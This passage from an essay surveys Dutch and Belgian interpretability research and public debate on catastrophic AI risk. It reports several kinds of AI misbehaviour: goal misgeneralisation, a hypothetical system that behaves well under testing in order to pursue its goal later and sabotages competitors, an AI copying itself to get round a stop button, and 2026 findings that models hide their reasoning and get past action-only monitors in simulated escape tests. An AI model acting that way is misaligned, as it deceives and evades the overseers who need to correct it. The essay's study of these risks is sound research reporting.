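The review is cautious about the safety researchers' main hope. It describes as unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for failures that behavioural tests handle badly, such as a model deceiving its developers. The open problems it lists include incomplete explanations, larger models, new situations and deliberate attempts to defeat the methods. It also warns that partial or mistaken explanations can create false confidence, and that the features found by one common type of network can change when researchers retrain it from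 a different random start.

Model size is a practical obstacle for the Amsterdam work too. Hanna's date circuit came from a 12-layer model, and circuit-tracer, at its release, handled models of up to 14 billion parameters. Like MIRAGE, circuit-tracer needs access to the model's weights, so it can't be used on closed commercial systems.

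## What these groups say about catastrophic risk, 2023 to 2026

Circuit research came to Amsterdam partly through AI safety organisations, but most interpretability researchers in the Netherlands and Belgium give reasons other than catastrophic risk for their work. A few in Amsterdam do cite this risk. Academics in other fields have argued publicly about whether the risk is real.

### The reasons they give

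The most direct evidence comes from researchers' project justifications and calls for contributions. InDeep describes its aims in terms of users, such as people who search legal documents or correct translations. Its planned activities include masterclasses for companies, citizen science projects and nights in a museum, but nothing on AI safety. The meetings it lists from 2023 to 2025 mostly follow the same pattern. A Groningen philosopher's 2024 talk on standards for deciding whether a language model has beliefs came closest to the concerns of safety researchers, who want to detect when a model's answers differ from what it represents internally as true.

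The 2026 call for papers from BlackboxNLP lists 16 topics, but not safety, alignment or catastrophic risk. The list does include mechanistic interpretability, ways to steer a model's output and the study of its failures, which also interest safety researchers.

In a 2023 interview with the University of Amsterdam, Zuidema said that language models invent facts and repeat stereotypes, and that the group wanted to understand them to make them more reliable. Rochelle Choenni, then a doctoral candidate at the ILLC, had collected more than 2,000 stereotypes from search engines. Choenni found that extra training on Fox News gave a model a more positive picture of police officers, while training on *The New Yorker* gave it a more negative one. Raquel Fernández, a professor at the institute, wanted chatbots that work well in education and health care. Zuidema also hoped for a law requiring the use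 of language models to meet "safety demands". The interview doesn't specify these demands, but it covers errors, discrimination and changes to people's jobs. Two years later, Gabriele Sarti's Groningen thesis on translation cited benefits to users as the reason for studying a model's internals.

Catastrophic risk therefore plays little part in how these groups publicly justify their research. The same documents are weaker evidence of what individual researchers believe, because people would not normally give their views on human extinction in a grant description or a call for papers. InDeep also won its grant in 2020, two years before ChatGPT made the subject familiar to most people.

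### Safety research in Amsterdam

Leonard Bereska studied transformers as a doctoral researcher under Efstratios Gavves at the University of Amsterdam. In a talk in Delft, Bereska (2023) named existential risk, a threat to the future of humanity, as a reason to work on alignment. Alignment is the problem of ensuring that powerful AI systems pursue what their operators intend. In the slides, Bereska also gave the audience a more practical reason, that public fear of AI might threaten their jobs and alignment research could be a way to avoid this.

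Bereska's argument begins with small failures. If researchers want a robot arm to stack a red toy block on another block, and reward it for raising the red one, the arm can earn the reward by flipping the block over, because nobody specified the goal precisely enough. In another experiment, the reward was correct. An agent had to visit spheres in a certain order, and during training it learned to follow a ball that was already doing so. In the test, following the ball was wrong, but the agent continued to follow it competently.

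A much more capable system might also learn the wrong goal and, if it could tell training from real use, pursue it only after training. Safety researchers hope to use interpretability in such cases to find what behavioural tests miss. Going from a toy block to a deceptive system is a large step, and the examples establish only that training can produce goals nobody intended.

Bereska co-founded the AI Safety Initiative Amsterdam, which wanted to make the Netherlands a centre for AI safety when most attention went to London and the United States. In October 2023, the initiative held an evening on AI risk, sponsored by ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers. The keynote speaker was Ajeya Cotra, who led technical safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, an American foundation. The four panellists worked on active learning, probabilistic models, human vision and generative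 models. Their biographies didn't mention interpretability, although one of them, Tim Bakker, also prepared a lecture on how a network's internal structure develops during training. The organisers asked the panellists which scenarios worried them most, from biased systems to an AI takeover, and whether technical solutions could be enough.

Bereska's list of talks and teaching, *academic*, also records a question session with OpenAI on existential risk in September 2023, reading groups in early 2024, and lectures on AI safety in an Amsterdam master's course. Delft had a similar student initiative. The Dutch safety community was therefore active by 2023, but it developed alongside the language groups, and its public events drew mainly on other parts of machine learning.

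### A way to prevent catastrophe, with its own dangers

Bereska and Gavves (2024) make the region's most detailed case for interpretability as a safety measure in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. They argue that it could help developers at every stage of a model's development. Before training, developers could choose designs that are easier to understand. During training, they could look for early signs that the model is learning the wrong goal and try to correct it. After training, they could test whether the model's answers match what it represents internally, and screen it for deception.

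Some of the other uses they discuss are much more speculative. If a model contained a representation of human values and a separate process that searches for actions, researchers might be able to redirect the search towards those values. Nobody knows whether advanced models will have this structure. Evidence from inside a model could also affect people's decisions, because a company would find it harder to dismiss a documented case of a model pursuing a hidden goal than a theoretical argument.

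Bereska and Gavves also warn that knowing how a model works can help someone build a more powerful one. They say that interpretability had little such effect in the past, but they cite recent exceptions, including new network designs inspired by induction heads and faster models inspired by the logit lens. Interpreting large models may require automating the research, which could help AI systems improve themselves quickly. Some researchers therefore recommend publishing selectively, which fits poorly with the Dutch groups' open software and public toolkits.

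Many of the methods also have harmful uses. An editing method that removes dangerous knowledge from a model could also remove facts that a government dislikes, and De Cao and colleagues warned that their fact editor could insert false ones. People who overestimate what interpretability can do may also trust a model that they should have kept under control. This last danger is the most immediate, because in the earlier work on probes and random networks, researchers saw convincing explanations of networks that had learned nothing.

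The method suits risks that come from a model's internals, such as deception. It is less suited to gradual changes in society, such as an economy that comes to work against human interests even though no single system has a hidden goal. Bereska and Gavves point out that researchers' opinions of its usefulness depend largely on which of these scenarios they consider likely.

The review resembles the language groups' work more in its methods than in its stated motives. Its examples of circuits include Michael Hanna's Amsterdam study of dates. It also recommends combining probes with interventions, as the Amsterdam researchers did in 2018 when they repaired an LSTM's hidden states.

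Angela van Sprang, at the ILLC, has approached oversight through model design, and gave a talk on concept bottleneck models at a workshop on AI and quantum technology in October 2025. Overseeing a model through its concepts works best when people can list the relevant ones in advance, as they can for birds or medical images, and would be much harder for a general-purpose agent that writes software and sends emails. The other talks in that session were about how society should handle new technologies, such as recommender systems, so the talk is good evidence of interest in oversight but not of a particular view on extinction.

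### The wider Dutch and Belgian debate

Academics in other fields have taken clearer positions. Each of the first four discussed here has a view on what it means that nobody fully understands these systems, though none does interpretability research.

Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology, thinks that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already causes. Van Heezik (2023) reports his view in *Losgeslagen superintelligentie*, an article for the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer*. Dobbe considers superintelligence a convenient subject for technology companies because focusing on possible future problems helps them avoid regulation. He attributes much of the interest in it to opportunism, since donors have put millions into think tanks and attract students with prizes and scholarships.

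Van Heezik gives some support for the suspicion about companies. While OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman was warning politicians about AI, the company was lobbying the European Union to keep ChatGPT out of the most strictly regulated category. This is a good reason to be wary of the company's motives, but it is little evidence of how large the risk is, because a company can exploit a real danger.

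Joep Meindertsma, the Dutch founder of the campaign group PauseAI, disputes the idea that one concern crowds out the other, saying that people who worry about extinction are also alert to other dangers. But when he drafted a Dutch petition in 2023, he shifted the emphasis from existential risk to bias, disinformation and privacy because fewer people would have signed the first draft. Some digital rights organisations still refused to sign. At least one person in Amsterdam worked on both concerns, since Bereska also supervised master's theses on bias in language models and discrimination in hiring.

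Pim Haselager, a professor of AI in Nijmegen with training in psychology and philosophy, is more afraid of people than of machines. In *When it comes to AI, we are a bit like children*, a 2025 interview with the university magazine Vox, he compared AI to a chainsaw, which can do great damage but can't decide what it wants. He did not expect machines with real understanding, sentience and general intelligence any time soon. He thinks the real problem is how to stop large companies and their owners from abusing the power AI gives them, and that worrying about superintelligence distracts from it.

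Haselager called the lack of transparency a "much more profound and a much more urgent issue" than superintelligence. He also objected that people already delegate decisions about health care, finance and policing to systems that don't understand what they are dealing with. His concern about transparency is a strong argument for interpretability, and it doesn't assume anything about catastrophe. His argument against fearing superintelligence is less convincing where it depends on sentience. The agent that followed the wrong ball had no feelings or self-awareness, yet it pursued a goal its designers did not want.

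Several researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e) signed an open letter in spring 2023 calling for a pause in large AI experiments. One of them was Wim Nuijten, scientific director of the university's AI institute. In TU/e's *No one knows for sure where we are now*, Nuijten said that future systems might be able to end life on earth, although he didn't think GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could do so. He had once expected AI with general human-level abilities to take 40 or 50 years, but now thought it might take fewer than 20.

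Nuijten sees the lack of understanding as part of the danger. The developers of GPT-4 knew its design but not why it gave particular answers, so he doubted that it could meet the human oversight requirement in the European Union's planned AI Act. A stop button might not help either, because a sufficiently capable system could discover it and copy itself elsewhere. He still opposed making GPT-4's design public, comparing this to making nuclear weapons easy to build. Methods such as MIRAGE and circuit-tracer require access to a model's weights, so if companies keep their strongest models secret for safety reasons, university researchers can't check what is happening inside them without special access.

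Lode Lauwaert, a philosopher at KU Leuven, changed his mind about which risks deserve attention. In *Wat niemand ons vertelt (ook ChatGPT niet)* ("What nobody tells us, not even ChatGPT"), Lauwaert (2025) calls himself a techno-optimist and expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine and elsewhere. But he argues that the advances in computing power and data that make AI useful can also make it catastrophic. Earlier technologies led to the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki and damaged the ozone layer, so he considers it reasonable to expect that some AI will cause disasters too. This comparison supports preparing for serious accidents, but it can't be used to estimate how likely human extinction is.

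The dangers he has in mind are bioterrorism, AI in the control of nuclear weapons, accidents caused by a race between companies, the concentration of power, and superintelligence. He makes part of the case in an invented conversation between Nadia, an AI researcher, and Thomas, who once studied philosophy. Nadia describes a system that a company uses to maximise profit. It works so well that the company gives it more and more freedom, and it finds ways to sabotage competitors and weaken regulation. It does this because these are effective steps towards its goal, not out of ill will.

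Thomas suggests testing the system first. Nadia replies that a very capable system might behave ethically during the test because doing so helps it reach its goal later. When he objects that machines can't lie, she says this doesn't matter, because a system built to obtain five euros could, without consciousness or intentions, pretend to be a person in need if it had learned in training that people help those in need.

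Lauwaert believes that entrepreneurs and ethicists have misled the public by concentrating on AI's benefits and on familiar problems such as discrimination, disinformation and transparency. By transparency he means cases like a bank that can't explain why its system refused a loan, a problem that Martens and others in Antwerp work on. Lauwaert thinks people neglect large-scale risks, but he rejects a complete halt to AI development. Bereska and Gavves want to use research related to the Antwerp work against those risks.

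Vincent Ginis of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel was also worried. After the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he complained in the newspaper *De Standaard* that the meeting had been about publicity and power. In *Is er iemand nog bekommerd om de gevaren van AI* ("Is anyone still concerned about the dangers of AI"), he compared the summit to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which the world ignores an approaching catastrophe.

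### September 2026

The argument reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that AI companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. The Dutch current affairs programme EenVandaag reported in *Verliezen we de controle over AI?* (2026) that colleagues responded that there was a more than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity within ten years.

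A week later, Bits of Freedom's *Nu het AI-monster zich tegen de maker keert* (2026) called the reaction hysteria. Nadia Benaissa, a policy adviser at the digital rights organisation, wrote that the risks people had warned about for years were already part of many people's daily lives. In her view, AI developers were raising the alarm because they were now at risk themselves.

Eleven academics, writers and technologists objected to the 10% figure in a letter to the magazine Vrij Nederland. They were responding to Alexander Klöpping, a technology commentator who had discussed the chance of extinction on a television talk show. The signers included Iris van Rooij in Nijmegen, Felienne Hermans at the VU, Antal van den Bosch in Utrecht and Cynthia Liem in Delft. Van Rooij's signature makes the letter the clearest public response from someone close to the research on language models and human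 cognition. She is a critic of that research who rejects language models as theories of the mind, and she does not develop interpretability methods.

The signers said that nobody had given any basis for the 10%. They objected to describing AI systems as panicking or acting on their own initiative, because panic requires a body. They argued that "intelligence" is not a single measurable quantity like temperature, so the claim that AI is becoming smarter than people has no clear meaning. In their view, a hack carried out partly with language models was serious but did not show that an independent being was trying to escape. They added that an AI agent always depends on ordinary software and network connections, which people can monitor and shut off.

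The objection to the number is fair, because a personal estimate is not a measurement and repeating it on television doesn't make it more reliable. But the lack of a good calculation isn't evidence that the true figure is low. The argument about panic corrects a misleading description but, for the reason Nadia gives Thomas, doesn't settle whether a system could do harm. The most relevant claim is that people can cut off an agent's access, which is true in principle, but only if they notice a problem in time.

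The letter also gives reason not to infer researchers' views from their silence. Some academics supported it only anonymously because they feared trouble on campus, and the signers mentioned a common worry that scientists who appear in the media too often lose their colleagues' respect. Researchers who think the danger is real could have similar reasons to stay quiet. WeesperNieuws' *Weesper AI-onderzoeker Jelle Zuidema te gast bij Science Café Weesp* (2026) announced a public talk by Zuidema on 27 October about how AI works. He was therefore willing to explain the technology during the controversy, but we can't infer from this what he thinks about the chance of catastrophe.

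### Why the language groups are less involved

Funding explains part of the gap. InDeep's grant was for work with outside organisations, so it made sense to promise results those partners could use. Money for safety research comes through other channels. Van Heezik reports that by 2023 Open Philanthropy had put almost half a billion dollars into recruiting people to safety research, with fellowships worth 80,000 dollars a year. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced 60 projects under its £27 million Alignment Project.

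Such opportunities can affect what people study. Hanna did his first circuit research in a programme run by a safety organisation and later joined a fellowship at Anthropic. But researchers also choose which grants to apply for, so funding may reflect their interests as much as it shapes them. In his complaint about scholarships, Dobbe also attributes people's views to funding, but he says money creates concern about extinction instead of discouraging it.

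These researchers' training is probably just as important. They can study whether grammar can be learned from text, or what a speech model encodes about Dutch vowels, without needing a view on catastrophic risk. Safety researchers more often start from a feared outcome and look for a method that could prevent it. Hanna's career suggests that this is a difference in habits and interests, and that people with a background in language research can also work on safety.

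Conferences can reinforce those habits. Researchers write for the reviewers they expect, and the BlackboxNLP organisers ask for work inspired by machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience. But they also invite opinion pieces and let authors add a section on ethics and broader impacts, so a paper about catastrophic risk would fit. The organisers wrote the 2026 call well after the 2023 panel on mechanistic interpretability, so lack of contact with safety researchers can no longer be the reason for leaving the subject out.

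The remaining explanation is disagreement about the risk itself. Van Rooij and the other signers of the letter clearly disagree with the most alarming claims. Zuidema, Alishahi, Bisazza and most of the others whose work is central here have made no comparable public statement, so it would be a mistake to count them as sceptics or as secretly worried. The purpose of the grant and the questions that first attracted people to the field explain InDeep's silence well enough without any assumption about their beliefs.

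### When monitoring gets harder

A finding from December 2026 connects the language groups' methods more directly to safety, whatever the groups' motives. Developers increasingly use AI models as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. To catch harmful behaviour, they often have a second model read the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes as it works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used their pre-release tests of new models to track the properties that make this monitoring possible. They report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

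UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning text shows when asked. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute also cites recent incidents in which agents did not behave as intended, including one during its own testing.

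This weakens the reassurance in the letter to *Vrij Nederland*. The signers had asked whether the models in the news had really escaped, or whether there had been no good monitoring tools. The British results suggest that a lack of monitoring is also a serious problem, because people need to know that an agent is misusing a network connection before they can respond by closing it.

If a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, evidence from inside the model becomes more valuable. A chain of thought can be plausible but not faithful, meaning that it sensibly explains an answer the model reached in another way. Probes, checked with interventions and comparisons with untrained networks, might detect information that the written reasoning leaves out.

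So far, this is mainly an argument for doing the research. The Dutch and Belgian groups developed most of their methods on small models and narrow questions, such as which noun determines a verb. A safety team would need to detect deception in models many times larger, and there is no agreed label for deception to train a probe on. UK AISI itself says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. A model that can control its reasoning text might also learn to make its hidden states harder to read, which isn't a concern with an LSTM that processes *The key to the cabinets*. The controls that Tilburg and Amsterdam researchers developed guard against probe results that are misleading by accident. Researchers would need new tests to find out how well these controls work when a model systematically makes the results misleading.
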